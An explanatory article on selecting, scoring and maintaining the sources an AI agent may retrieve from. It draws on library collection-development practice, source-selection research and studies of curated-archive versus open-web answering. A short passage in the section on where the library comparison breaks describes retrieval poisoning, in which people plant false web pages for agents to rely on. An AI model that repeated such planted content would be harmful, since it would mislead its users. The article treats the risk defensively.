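# Choosing and maintaining the sources an AI agent may retrieve from

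## Retrieval, allowlists and library selection explained

A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text up to some date. That text leaves out later events and the private documents of any company or hospital that wants to use the model. Developers make up for this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, presented the framework in 2020, according to UBC Wiki's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG)*, a guide for librarians. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as search. Its retrieval corpus is everything it can retrieve, whether stored documents or permitted websites.

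Somebody has to choose what goes into that corpus. The crudest method is an allowlist, a list of the only sources the agent may use. Librarians have faced a similar choice for much longer. They call the work collection development, which means deciding what to acquire, keep and remove for a defined group of users.

### One question, followed through an agent

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, follows a small question from start to finish: the birth date of the American mathematician Claude Shannon. The model's first output is a request to search, with the query "claude shannon birth date". The search service sends back the address, title and content of Shannon's Wikipedia page, along with a field showing when the site last changed. This material goes into the model's context, the text that the model works from as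 it writes. The model then gives the answer, April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a citation with the page's address and a short quotation. (The quotation, as Anthropic prints it, contains the date and breaks off before any mention of Petoskey.)

According to Anthropic, Claude by default searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts, though developers can instruct it to search more or less often. An allowlist does not affect answers that come from the model's memory.

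Agents repeat the same steps for harder questions. Anthropic says a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. OpenAI's web search tool has three actions: searching, opening a page, and finding text within the page. *OpenResearcher* (2026), a project that generates examples of long research tasks, uses the same three. According to OpenAI, models often consult more pages than they cite, so a user who checks every citation may still not have seen everything that shaped the answer. OpenAI offers developers the complete list of pages consulted.

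Retrieving from stored documents takes more steps. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes a typical arrangement. The system cuts each file into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each chunk overlapping the next by 400. It converts every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings are to the question's. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65% on similarity of meaning even though it shares no keywords with the question, compared with 28% for a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares many words with it.

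Only the highest-ranked results reach the model. An older version of OpenAI's file search tool rewrote the question, split it into several searches where necessary, combined keyword and meaning-based results, ranked them again, and put at most 20 chunks into the context. A manual of 100,000 tokens makes about 250 overlapping chunks at that tool's settings, so fewer than a tenth of them would reach the model.

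This ranking does not measure truth. A sentence placing the first landing in July 1959 would probably score about as well as the correct one, because it is just as relevant to the question. Ranking therefore does not filter out errors in sources that nobody has checked beforehand.

Admitting a good document does not guarantee that the model will receive it. *Re:CAP* (2026) describes a research assistant that answers a question about a central bank's announcement from the policy statement and the lead news story. It misses the updated projections, the press conference transcript and the recorded dissents, all of which are in the same corpus. The usual evaluation tools do not catch this because they score the answer and the retrieved passages, but not what the retriever missed. When an answer is missing, the cause may therefore be the search rather than the list of sources.

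### Stored corpus, approved domains, open web

Operators can give an agent its reading in three main ways, which differ in what exactly somebody has approved.

With a stored corpus, the operator keeps copies of the sources. *Library LedAI* (2025) describes Kingbot, a library chatbot. A student employee built its first RAG version in 2023 on top of the library's existing knowledge base. A person can read all of such a collection before the agent does, and the text stays the same until someone replaces it, but it also goes out of date without any warning.

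Live search limited to approved domains works differently because the developer approves an address, and whoever runs the site can later change what appears there. OpenAI lets a developer list up to 100 allowed domains, and approving a domain also admits its subdomains. OpenAI's worked example is a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, with a list containing PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two American agencies, the CDC and the FDA. Anthropic also accepts a path, so a developer can allow one section of a site.

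When an agent searches the open web, the search engine's ranking determines which sources it finds. Products often start with this arrangement. ChatGPT's deep research feature, for example, can by default read the whole public web and any files the user uploads. Users can also list particular sites, and OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a switch that controls how the agent uses the list. The agent searches only the listed sites when the switch is off, but when it is on, the agent gives those sites more weight and searches the rest of the web too. Only the first setting is an allowlist, and an operator who confuses the two will wrongly believe that the agent is restricted to the listed sites.

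### The library cycle

Library practice starts with a written policy. VCU Libraries' *Collection Development Policies*, a guide for health sciences libraries, recommends that the policy name the programmes and people the collection supports, the subjects and depth it aims for, the criteria for selection and removal, how often to review the policy, and who may change it. The last item is easy to overlook. Many technical teams could produce their list of allowed domains, but probably fewer could say who may add to it and on what grounds.

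The rest of the cycle follows from the policy. Kentucky Department for Libraries and Archives' *Collection Development* sets out selection, acquisition, cataloguing and maintenance, with the library director answerable for whether the selections fit the policy. Three of the librarian's instruments will matter most for agents:

- Selection criteria are the written tests a source must meet to be admitted, such as scope, publication date, cost, and the authority of the author or publisher.
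- An authority file is a controlled set of records giving each person or body one identity, with its variant, earlier and later names.
- Deselection, or weeding, is the planned removal of items that no longer serve the collection.

For weeding, the Kentucky guidance points to a checklist with the acronym MUSTIE: misleading, ugly, superseded, trivial, irrelevant, or available elsewhere. "Ugly" means worn out beyond mending and has no obvious counterpart in a database. The other criteria carry over fairly well, except that a library can discard a book its readers can borrow from another library, while an agent has no similar way to get a source outside its allowlist.

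Very little of this seems to have been applied to AI retrieval. The nearest precedent is *The Librarian Skillset and the Needs of Artificial Intelligence* (Harper and Groth, 2025), which matches the competencies that library associations expect of their members against the skills that AI development requires. In a few sentences, it observes that collection development can be applied to designing the corpora of RAG systems, and that such a corpus must cover the questions its users are likely to ask. It gives no procedure and tests nothing, though neither was its purpose, and it notes that little has been published on librarians improving AI systems. UBC Wiki repeats the point in nearly the same words.

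Related work mostly addresses other questions. *Prospects of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Academic Library Search and Retrieval* (Bevara, Lund and colleagues, 2025) considers what RAG can do for library search. Chan's *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy* connects a language model to the Library of Congress's live authority records for cataloguing, because models without such access produce subject headings that look plausible but break the rules. Neither paper applies library methods to choosing which sources an agent may read. The step-by-step parallel between the library cycle and the care of a retrieval corpus therefore rests largely on analogy, and no experiment has yet compared a corpus managed by library methods with one managed without them.

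### The selection problem

Database researchers have stated the problem more exactly, though they were not thinking of libraries or language models. In *Less is More* (2012), Dong, Saha and Srivastava asked which sources to use when merging records from many databases. They proposed choosing the set of sources S that maximises gain minus cost, G(S) − C(S), within a given budget.

Their example used 894 online bookshops that together listed 1,265 computer science books. The largest shop covered 86% of the titles, and the two largest covered 96%. Ten shops covered 1,250 titles, but finding the remaining 15 took another 527 shops.

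Adding sources can make the combined answer less accurate. For 100 of the books, the researchers checked the true author list on the title page, then had the shops vote, adding them in order from most to least accurate. The number of correct lists rose to 93 after 583 shops, then fell to 78 once the remaining 311 were added. Giving accurate shops a heavier vote raised that final figure only to 80. Similarly, if a source that is right 90% of the time votes with two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, the combined accuracy is 79%, because the two weaker sources sometimes outvote the better one.

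The best set is also hard to find. Dong and colleagues showed that adding whichever source looks best at each step can produce an arbitrarily bad selection, because a source's value depends on which others are already included. Their randomised search selected 26 shops, with an estimated 97 correct lists out of 100. *SourceSplice* (2025) takes the same dependence into account when choosing data to train machine-learning models.

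For an agent the gain needs splitting in two, since a wrong answer can be much worse than none. Let A(S) be the number of users' questions that the agent answers well from the set S, H(S) the harm from bad sources in S, and U(S) the cost of upkeep, all in the same unit. The operator wants the set that maximises

A(S) − H(S) − U(S).

In an invented example, an agent for pharmacists gets 100 questions a day. Admitting a certain website would let it answer five more correctly but would turn one correct answer into a wrong dose, so A(S) rises by four. If the operator judges that a wrong dose cancels ten good answers, the site should stay out. If it cancels only three, the site should be admitted, provided that a day's upkeep costs less than one good answer is worth. The decision depends on how heavily the operator weighs a wrong dose, which no experiment supplies. The operator has to judge that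 from who the users are and what they will do with the answer, which is one reason to write the policy before the list.

The upkeep term deserves more attention than it usually gets. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) notes that most research on RAG treats evidence as free to access, and it studies systems that must decide whether a more expensive source is worth paying for. Besides paying any subscription fees, somebody must recheck each source from time to time. *Characterizing and Selecting Fresh Data Sources*, by Rekatsinas, Dong and Srivastava, notes that the original source-selection problem assumed static sources. For sources that change, *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a method that chooses which ones to use and how often to fetch each.

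Choosing sources for an agent is a similar problem and can go wrong in the same two ways, but none of the bookshop figures transfer directly. A language model does not count votes, and the researchers could measure accuracy because each book has one correct author list that someone can look up.

Someone choosing sources can err by admitting a bad one or excluding a needed one. The first error is easier to notice because the wrong answer comes with a citation. The second may leave no trace, and it can also lead to a wrong answer instead of an admission that the information is missing. UBC Wiki lists missing content among the causes of incorrect answers, because models struggle to recognise when they lack the information to reply.

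Librarians have argued for decades about wrongly rejecting books. *Not Censorship But Selection*, published in 1953 by the American librarian Asheim, starts from the fact that no library can hold everything, so some books must be rejected. It distinguishes selectors, who look for reasons to keep a book, from censors, who look for reasons to reject it. Pinnell-Stevens's *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* later applied this argument to the internet. The distinction is useful for security-minded teams, who tend to refuse any source they can fault. But Asheim wanted selectors to judge a book as a whole, letting its strengths outweigh minor faults, and criticized censors for condemning books on isolated passages. An agent that retrieves chunks sees little more than isolated passages. A sound history of medicine may contain two pages explaining a discarded treatment, and the model may receive only those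 two pages.

### Where the library comparison breaks

Choosing sources for an allowlist is like library selection. In both, a named person is responsible for choosing a limited set of sources for known users, with written criteria and a routine for removal. The two differ in what happens after the choice is made.

Unlike a printed book, a web page can change after it has been selected, so the content that was approved may no longer be there. Libraries have a somewhat similar problem with electronic books. The Kentucky Department for Libraries and Archives warns that some e-book licences expire after a set time or number of loans. But the library agrees to those terms in advance, whereas a website can change without notice.

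A library can keep two editions of a drug handbook because readers can check the dates and put the older one back. A model that receives passages from both in one context may combine them into a single fluent paragraph. UBC Wiki describes the result as a response that merges outdated and updated information in a misleading way. This may happen even when each passage comes from a respectable source and the older one was right when written. An agent's corpus that holds both editions therefore needs some mark to tell them apart.

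Deliberate deception is a greater risk with web pages than with library books. Few people would get a book published, reviewed and bought by libraries just to plant one false statement, although this protection is weaker than it was. WebJunction reports that the public library in Salt Lake County set up a working group on AI-generated materials, with false or misleading content among its concerns. A web page costs almost nothing to put up, and some people plant pages for agents to retrieve and rely on, which is known as retrieval poisoning. The bookshop calculations don't cover such people, because Dong and colleagues considered only sources more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. That assumption is fair for careless booksellers but poor for someone who has chosen the false value in advance.

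## Deciding what the collection must cover

The written policy has to settle what the collection is for before anyone judges individual sources. In *Guidelines for a Collection Development Policy Using the Conspectus Model*, a handbook for the International Federation of Library Associations, Biblarz (2001) argues that a library needs a written policy mainly because events and individual enthusiasms otherwise determine what it buys, leaving it with a random set of resources. An agent's allowlist can become random in the same way if someone adds a domain after each complaint about a missing answer.

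### What goes into the policy

The policy starts with the users and what they need the answers for. VCU Libraries advises health sciences libraries to separate core subjects from supplementary ones, and to decide whether they are collecting for research, teaching or clinical work. Under Simmons University Library's *Collection Development Policy 2023* (2023), for example, librarians buy for the courses the university currently teaches, because the library has neither the space nor the money to cover every field. They consider a book that a single professor wants for research only if money is left after they have met teaching needs.

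An operator can rank users' needs in the same way. If pharmacists will use the invented agent from the earlier example at the counter with a patient waiting, current doses and drug interactions come first, and the history of drug regulation can be added later.

Biblarz also asks for the regions a collection covers, the period its sources are about, and the period in which they were published. An agent's operator needs both periods. A 2024 history of penicillin and a 1950 prescribing manual deal with the same years, but the manual contains doses that a model might repeat as current advice.

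Operators must also decide which languages to cover, and they can easily guess wrong. AVA, the World Bank's research assistant for people who work on development policy, accepts questions in more than 60 languages, but 84% of the questions in its first months were in English, according to Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*. Users said in interviews that they mostly do their research and publish in English, whatever their native language.

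Each exclusion in the policy needs a matching instruction that tells the agent to decline questions on that topic. Without one, an agent with no veterinary sources may still answer a question about a dog, using human dosing tables or the model's memory.

Finally, the policy has to name the people who decide. At Simmons, each subject librarian is responsible for the collections in certain disciplines and keeps in touch with the faculty who teach them. Another librarian administers the budget with the director. Anyone at the university can request a title, but a librarian reviews it against the same considerations as any other purchase. An agent's operator could copy this almost unchanged by naming one person per subject who may admit sources and giving users a form to propose them.

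### How deep to go in each subject

Each subject on the list needs a stated depth of coverage, because "cardiology" could mean one textbook or ten thousand trial reports. Librarians describe depth with the Conspectus collecting levels. The Research Libraries Group developed this scale to evaluate research collections uniformly, and libraries later adopted it in their policies. The table follows the definitions in the Library of Congress' *Collecting Levels*, and its last column gives invented examples for the pharmacists' agent.

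| Level | What a library collects | Pharmacists' agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, out of scope | Nothing | Veterinary medicine |
| 1, minimal | A few very basic works | Foreign pharmacy law: the main statutes |
| 2, basic information | Up-to-date general works that introduce a subject and point to what exists elsewhere | Nutrition: a handbook and official advice |
| 3, instructional support | Enough for undergraduate and most graduate teaching | Common diseases: textbooks and treatment guidelines |
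| 4, research | The major published sources for dissertations and independent research, with older material kept | Drug interactions: trials, reviews and regulators' assessments |
| 5, comprehensive | As far as possible, every significant work in a defined field, in all applicable languages | Product labels: every version the national regulator has approved |

Levels can differ within a subject. In political science, the Library of Congress collects American works at level 5 and foreign works at level 4.

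Biblarz recommends recording three levels for each subject: the collection's current level, the level at which the library is now buying, and the level it wants to reach. The Library of Congress warns that its own levels are goals, which it may have to adjust if its budget or staff changes. Confusing the goal with the current level is a particular danger for an agent. If the goal for drug interactions is level 4 but the collection is at level 2, the operator should tell users this and expect the agent to decline many specialist questions until the collection reaches level 4.

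The level also affects how much old text the agent will retrieve. At levels 1 and 2, Biblarz tells librarians to review the collection often and withdraw superseded editions, although they may keep classics. At level 4, librarians keep older material for historical research. An operator who chooses level 4 for thorough coverage will therefore also store a lot of outdated advice.

The full Conspectus divides knowledge into 24 divisions, 500 categories and 4,000 subjects. Few agents need that much detail; a page listing a dozen subjects, with a level for each, would probably do. One weakness of the levels is that they describe what a collection contains, so a collection can meet the definition of level 3 and still lack the answers its users want.

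### Testing coverage with questions

Coverage is the share of users' questions that the permitted sources can answer. Biblarz divides methods for evaluating a collection into those that compare its contents with an outside standard, such as a list of recommended titles, and those that look at how people use it. She recommends combining them. An operator can apply the second kind to an agent with fairly little effort by collecting a set of questions, running them, and having people who know the subject judge the answers.

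Evrópuvefur is a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. It had been largely dormant since 2013, and the university was reviving it for the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for the service's new AI system to answer questions. In one, Google's Gemini model worked from the service's own archive of about 670 articles, which experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013, and which nobody had updated since. In the other, the model searched the open web, with instructions to prefer a list of reputable sites.

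The service had no users yet, so the team had to produce realistic questions. They took passages from a fact-checking project that followed the referendum debate and grouped them by meaning to find recurring themes. Within each theme they picked passages that were relevant but unlike one another, and a model wrote questions from them. A second model checked that each question made sense on its own, and the team removed near-duplicates. This left 287 questions, mostly about reasoning and competing positions. The method suits any operator who has text about users' concerns but no record of their questions, though Einarsson and colleagues admit that real citizens may ask about other things. With a random sample of 287 questions, a measured coverage of 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with about ten for a sample of 100.

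The model answered every question both ways. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers, for about €10 each, and produced 551 evaluations. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether it addressed the question and was factually accurate. They could also flag any cited source as unfit.

### What the Icelandic reviewers found

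Web search addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the archive. Reviewers saw both answers for 179 questions. Web search alone succeeded on 82 of these, and the archive alone succeeded on 8.

Most of the archive's failures were abstentions, in which the model wrote that its sources did not answer the question, as it had been instructed to do. This kind of disclaimer appeared in 87% of the failed archive answers and 70% of all archive answers, so quite a few answers with a disclaimer still gave the reviewer enough information to pass. Web answers almost never contained one, and their failures were more unusual. The model twice returned its search notes instead of a finished answer, and it sometimes answered a slightly different question, often because the original question contained a false premise.

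Einarsson and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the archive's age. Age is surely part of the cause, but the archive was probably also too small, since it also failed on 55% of questions about historical context, where a collection from 2013 should be at less of a disadvantage.

The weakness of the web answers was their sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read (65 of 187). Of their 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The average web answer cited nearly six sources, so reviewers flagged about a tenth of all citations. They explained 77 of the flags in writing, and the most common objections were that a source was partisan (17 comments), that it was an opinion piece (16), and that the answer relied on a secondary report when the original was available (15). Reviewers also objected to blogs, Wikipedia, broken links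 and pages without references. Whether a source is suitable can depend on the question. One reviewer who had flagged a page elsewhere called the same page perfectly suitable for a question about what people were saying in the debate.

Reading the answers would not have exposed all of these sources. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as well as the rest, and the reviewers found no significant difference in invented content. But they were willing to publish 47% of the answers with a flagged source, compared with 81% of those without one. Flagging the cited sources also cannot reveal a good source that is missing. None of the model's 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, although RÚV did appear when the team reran the questions in a slightly different set-up.

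Across all evaluations, the web was also more accurate, by 81% to 71%. But an answer that declines the question tends to fail several criteria at once. When the team counted only evaluations in which the answer had addressed the question, the archive was 89% accurate and the web 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The archive was clearly ahead on the relevance of its sources (78% against 65%) and on whether the answer was publishable with minor edits (87% against 72%). Even this comparison is rough, because the questions the archive could answer may have been easier.

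The flag rates are not a fair comparison of the two paths. Reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date, which they did in 6% of archive answers, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. They could also see which kind of source they were judging. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six, so most flags are one person's opinion. When two reviewers scored the same answer, they agreed only 66% of the time on whether it addressed the question. That disagreement cannot explain a gap of 43 points, but the smaller differences are less certain.

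The study also compares the web with a neglected archive, and a well-kept one might do far better. Karnatak and colleagues found that AVA, which answers only from World Bank reports, declined between 40% and 70% of questions when it had about 50 reports. In July 2025 the Bank enlarged the collection to more than 4,000, and the rate fell below 10% and stayed there. Evidently, a system with a curated collection need not decline half the questions it receives. AVA's figure is not quite comparable with the study's, however, because it counts refusals and nobody checked whether each answer was right.

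### How costly a wrong answer has to be

An operator choosing between the two Icelandic systems can compare how many accurate and inaccurate answers each would give to 100 questions. The archive system would address 48.5 of them and get 89% of those right, for about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones. The web system would address 91.5 and get 85% of those right, for about 78 accurate answers and 14 inaccurate ones.

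Suppose that one wrong answer cancels out *k* right ones, and that a question left unanswered counts for nothing. Before rounding, the archive is then worth 43.2 − 5.3*k* and the web 77.8 − 13.7*k*. The two are equal when

*k* = (77.8 − 43.2) / (13.7 − 5.3) ≈ 4.1.

So the archive alone is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Many people would put the harm below that level for a question about EU fishing policy, but well above it for a question about a drug dose.

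The figure of four is uncertain because it depends on an accuracy difference that may not exist. If both systems were 87% accurate, the break-even point would rise to nearly seven. If the archive were 92% accurate and the web 82%, which the sample is too small to rule out, the break-even point would fall to about 2.4. "Inaccurate" also covers everything from a wrong date to a badly misleading answer, so an operator should look at which errors each system makes before choosing *k*.

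Leaving questions unanswered also has a downside. Some of AVA's users welcomed "I don't know" as a sign of honesty, and one called it half the answer. Another told the interviewers that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." If each unanswered question counts as losing a tenth of a right answer, the break-even point rises from 4.1 to about 4.6.

### Archive, web, or archive first

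In a third design, the agent searches the curated collection first, turns to the web only when the collection falls short, and marks which parts of its answer come from unapproved pages. Several of AVA's users asked for a similar feature, a referral to web results or another AI tool when AVA had no answer. Neither study tested this design, but we can estimate its performance from the Icelandic rates if we assume the web does as well on questions the archive can't answer as on questions in general.

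| Design, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated archive only | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Open web only | 78 | 14 | 9 |
| Archive first, then web | 83 | 12 | 4 |
| Same, if only a disclaimer triggers the web search | 78 | 11 | 11 |

*Estimates from the Icelandic rates, rounded, so a row may not add up to exactly 100.*

The last row allows for the 13% of archive failures in which the model did not indicate that anything was missing, and so would not have searched further. Even then, the combined design gives as many right answers as the web alone and fewer wrong ones. The leftover questions may well be harder than average, which would make the real advantage smaller.

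Whether to add the web to the archive again depends on *k*. Each answer the web adds has an 85% chance of being right and a 15% chance of being wrong, so the fallback is worth having as long as a wrong answer cancels fewer than about 5.7 right ones (85/15). Above that, the agent should use only the archive. The archive's answers are wrong 11% of the time, so once a wrong answer cancels more than about eight right ones (89/11), users would be better off with no agent. An operator who believes that a wrong dose cancels ten good answers therefore cannot make a system with these error rates safe enough just by keeping it off the web. The archive's answers would have to be more than 91% accurate to do more good than harm.

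The mark on web material is essential to the design. People who use a public service tend to assume that the institution stands behind its sources, and in Iceland a reviewer objected to at least one source in one in three web answers. The mark lets a pharmacist accept the part of an answer about interactions, which came from an approved handbook, and check the part that came from an unfamiliar site. People may not actually check, and Einarsson and colleagues list the effect of such signals on users among the things still to test.

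Falling back on the open web is a poor choice where people have a motive to plant false pages, because the agent searches the web on the subjects where the operator has no source to contradict them. An operator can also allow the fallback only for some subjects. The pharmacists' agent might search the web for opening hours and medicine shortages but never for doses.

### Filling the gaps from unanswered questions

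Once the agent is running, its log of unanswered questions shows where the collection is thin. If the agent can fall back on the web, every search outside the collection also marks a gap. Someone has to read this log before using it to add sources. Some questions fall outside the policy, and the agent was right to decline them. Others have an answer in the corpus that the search missed, as in *Re:CAP*'s example of the central bank, so another source would not help. Sometimes no good source exists. The selector can group the remaining questions by subject, compare each group with the level the policy sets, and look for sources that meet the usual criteria.

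Librarians have long bought what users ask for and argued about the practice. Much of the argument goes back to a 1979 study of the University of Pittsburgh's Hillman Library, in which Allen Kent and colleagues found that 39.8% of the books were never borrowed in their first six years. Advocates of demand-driven acquisition, in which a library buys a book once a user asks for it or tries to open it, have cited the figure ever since as proof that librarians are bad at predicting what people will read.

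The librarian Rick Anderson, one of those advocates, defended the figure in The Scholarly Kitchen (2016). Amy Fry of Bowling Green State University had collected other studies to refute it. Anderson tallied them and found that the average share of unborrowed books was almost exactly 40%. One reader objected that the match may well be a coincidence, since the individual results range from 14% to 70% and the studies cover periods from a few months to many years. Other readers pointed out that people also use books inside the library without borrowing them. The studies do support the more modest claim that professional selectors, working with care, regularly buy many books that nobody borrows for years.

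An agent's collection will include documents that the search never returns. They take up little space, but somebody has to keep rechecking them. Still, lack of use alone is a weak reason to remove a document, because a page on the antidote to a rare poison may go unread for five years and then matter a great deal.

To test whether users choose well when a library lets them, *The Scholarly Impact of Books Acquired via Approval Plan Selection, Librarian Orders* compared 4,347 books that the University of Nebraska–Lincoln added between 2003 and 2008. A third came from users' requests, a third from librarians' orders and a third from approval plans, under which a bookseller picks titles to fit a profile. The three groups were matched by subject. The table gives the average number of citations per book by 2016.

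| Field | Bookseller's plan | Librarians | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 161 | 362 | 276 |
| Sciences | 107 | 408 | 334 |
| Humanities | 49 | 65 | 97 |

Users beat the bookseller's plan in all three fields. Librarians did better than users in the social sciences and worse in the humanities, with no significant difference in the sciences. Citations measure influence on scholars rather than accuracy. About three-quarters of the requests came from graduate students and faculty, so an agent for the general public might get worse suggestions. Still, the result weakens the fear that users will fill a collection with poor choices, at least when the library sets conditions on what they may request, as Nebraska did.

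The bookseller's plan came last in every field. It is the nearest library equivalent to licensing a large ready-made package of content and considering the subject covered, which agents' operators may be tempted to do.

Demand can also be a misleading guide to what the collection must cover. Critics of demand-driven buying tell of a library whose budget quickly ran out when a class assignment sent students looking for books about bananas. A single news story can likewise fill an agent's log with requests on one topic, so a selector should count how many different people asked, and over how many weeks. Tyler and Boudreau (2024) note in *Will you still need me, will you still read me* that most of the evidence in favour of buying on request comes from new programmes, and that according to more recent research some of the advantage may disappear with time.

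Records of past use can also miss demand for subjects the collection barely covers. A mathematician who read Anderson's article recalled being the department's liaison with the university library. The mathematics librarian, hearing nothing from the faculty, had ordered more of whatever people were borrowing. Those orders suited the department as it had been fifteen or twenty years earlier. Most of its algebraists had since left and geometers had arrived, but the library had few geometry books to borrow, so the records showed no demand for geometry. The orders improved once the librarian found a way to ask the mathematicians directly.

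An agent's log also omits the questions people don't ask. Some users leave for Google after hearing "I don't know" twice, and others never ask about a subject because they have heard that the agent is useless on it. Operators therefore need to talk to users, including those who have stopped using the agent, and add questions on the missing subjects to the test set. They should also keep some test questions hidden from whoever selects the sources. Otherwise the selector can raise the coverage score by finding a page for each test question, without helping the agent answer users' other questions.

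## Judging whether a source should be admitted

Once the selector knows which subjects are short of sources, they can judge each candidate. Libraries do this with written selection criteria, which are similar from one library to another. Richmond Public Library's *Collection Development Strategy*, from Canada, lists eighteen criteria, including accuracy, currency, cost, demand and whether similar content already exists. It also covers the purpose of a work's creators as well as their competence. An agent's operator should assess these two separately, since the people who write a drug company's page about its own product may be very competent but want to sell it.

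When selectors have only a list of criteria, each must decide how much accuracy or demand is enough. RMIT, an Australian university, describes ideal, acceptable and unacceptable standards for each criterion. The table paraphrases the standards for seven criteria.

| Criterion | Ideal | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Peer-reviewed, with established editorial standards | Generally reliable, with some editorial guidelines | Outdated, factually wrong or without editorial oversight |
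| Relevance to teaching | Strong, for several programmes | Some, for existing needs | No evident link to current courses |
| Requests | Several, from different users or over time | At least one that directly supports teaching or research | None, or one without context |
| Overlap | Unique content | Partial overlap with the collection | Large overlap, and easy to get elsewhere |
| Cost per use | Low | Reasonable | Well above benchmarks |
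| Metadata | High quality and ready to use | Meets basic standards, may need work | Too poor for people to find the resource easily |
| Text mining and AI | Licence clearly defines permitted uses | Licence is vague | Licence forbids them or has no such clause |

The credibility row combines authority, accuracy and currency. An operator should score these separately, because a source can be strong on one and weak on another. Experts wrote the Icelandic archive, for example, but it was thirteen years out of date.

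Duplication wastes a library's money and shelf space, but for an agent, near-identical passages can fill the few places in the model's context, and five sites repeating one press release may look like five confirmations. Some overlap is still useful when the sources did their work independently, because a disagreement between them can reveal an error.

Libraries have also begun to write rules for AI-generated material. RMIT gives it as an example of content that may be unacceptable. MORE (2021), a group of Wisconsin libraries that revised its criteria in February 2026, asks members to make reasonable efforts not to buy such material. Members may keep an item they bought by mistake if it meets their usual criteria and the catalogue labels it as AI-generated. Work that a person wrote and AI only edited needs no label. Operators of AI agents have another reason to be careful, because a page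 that a model compiled from other pages is not independent evidence for the claims on those pages.

### What retrieval adds

An agent fetches a page by machine, perhaps months after the selector read it, so the selector has to ask some further questions:

- Does each document keep the same address? The Icelandic reviewers' written objections to web sources included six about broken links.
- Does the page show when its publisher first issued it and last revised it?
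- Can a reader see earlier versions, or at least what changed?
- Does the publisher have a correction policy, and do corrections appear on the page that was wrong?
- Can software fetch the text, and does the licence let an AI system use it?
- Who can write to the page: staff, invited contributors, or anyone with an account?

Reviewers who assess journals for MEDLINE, a large American database of biomedical articles, already ask similar questions. The National Library of Medicine's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE* suggests that they consider whether readers can download individual articles, in which formats, and whether the journal publishes on schedule.

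Accuracy matters most and is the hardest to measure. Suppose a pharmacist checks 20 randomly chosen passages from a site and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a source that bad would pass the check about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the pharmacist would need about 300 passages without an error. Few teams will do that for every candidate, so most have to rely on signs of a careful process, such as peer review, named editors and published corrections.

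### A scoring sheet

If everything went into one total, a source could make up for a fatal weakness with unrelated strengths. A forum where anybody can post drug doses might score very well on currency, demand and cost. The sheet should therefore begin with requirements that a source either meets or fails. Only the remaining qualities get scores, using RMIT's three standards: 2 for ideal, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. If *q* is the score for a quality and *w* its weight, the selector admits a source that meets every requirement and for which

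*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ ≥ *T*,

where *T* is a threshold that the team sets in advance. The next table tries this on three sources for the pharmacists' agent, with a threshold of 16 points out of 28. The sources, weights and scores are all invented.

| | Regulator's label database | Teaching hospital's dosing handbook | Pharmacy news site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: within the policy's scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
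| Required: no dangerous error in the sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required: editors control what appears | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required: a date on every page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Required: stable addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required: machine access and AI use allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority (weight 3) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Currency (weight 3) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Answers questions the agent now declines (weight 3) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
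| Version history and corrections (weight 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Little duplication (weight 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low cost, including upkeep (weight 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Decision | Admit | Refuse for now | Admit the news section only |

The handbook scores higher than the news site but is still excluded because its doses are undated, so a model could retrieve an outdated dose with no sign that it no longer applies. The hospital could fix this by adding dates. The news site fails as a whole because it publishes readers' columns unedited, though its news section would pass on its own.

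The news section's 17 points are only just enough. If currency had a weight of 2 instead of 3, the section would score 15 and not be admitted. Nobody can prove which weight is right, so the team should settle the weights before scoring anything and ask a second person to review any source within a few points of the threshold.

The National Library of Medicine judges each journal as a whole rather than by this sort of arithmetic. MEDLINE's reviewers look at a journal's scope, editorial policies, scientific rigour, production and impact, but they don't work from a fixed list of criteria. A good argument for this is that a journal can have all the right policies and still publish weak research. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily predict or check the decision. A small team whose members come and go will probably be better off with the sheet, because a successor can see why each source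 was admitted.

Any sheet will sometimes lead to a decision that the team thinks is wrong. RMIT generally acquires a resource that falls below its acceptable standard only if it is essential to teaching, learning or research. An agent's operator could allow similar exceptions, each with a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date.

### Whole sites, sections and single documents

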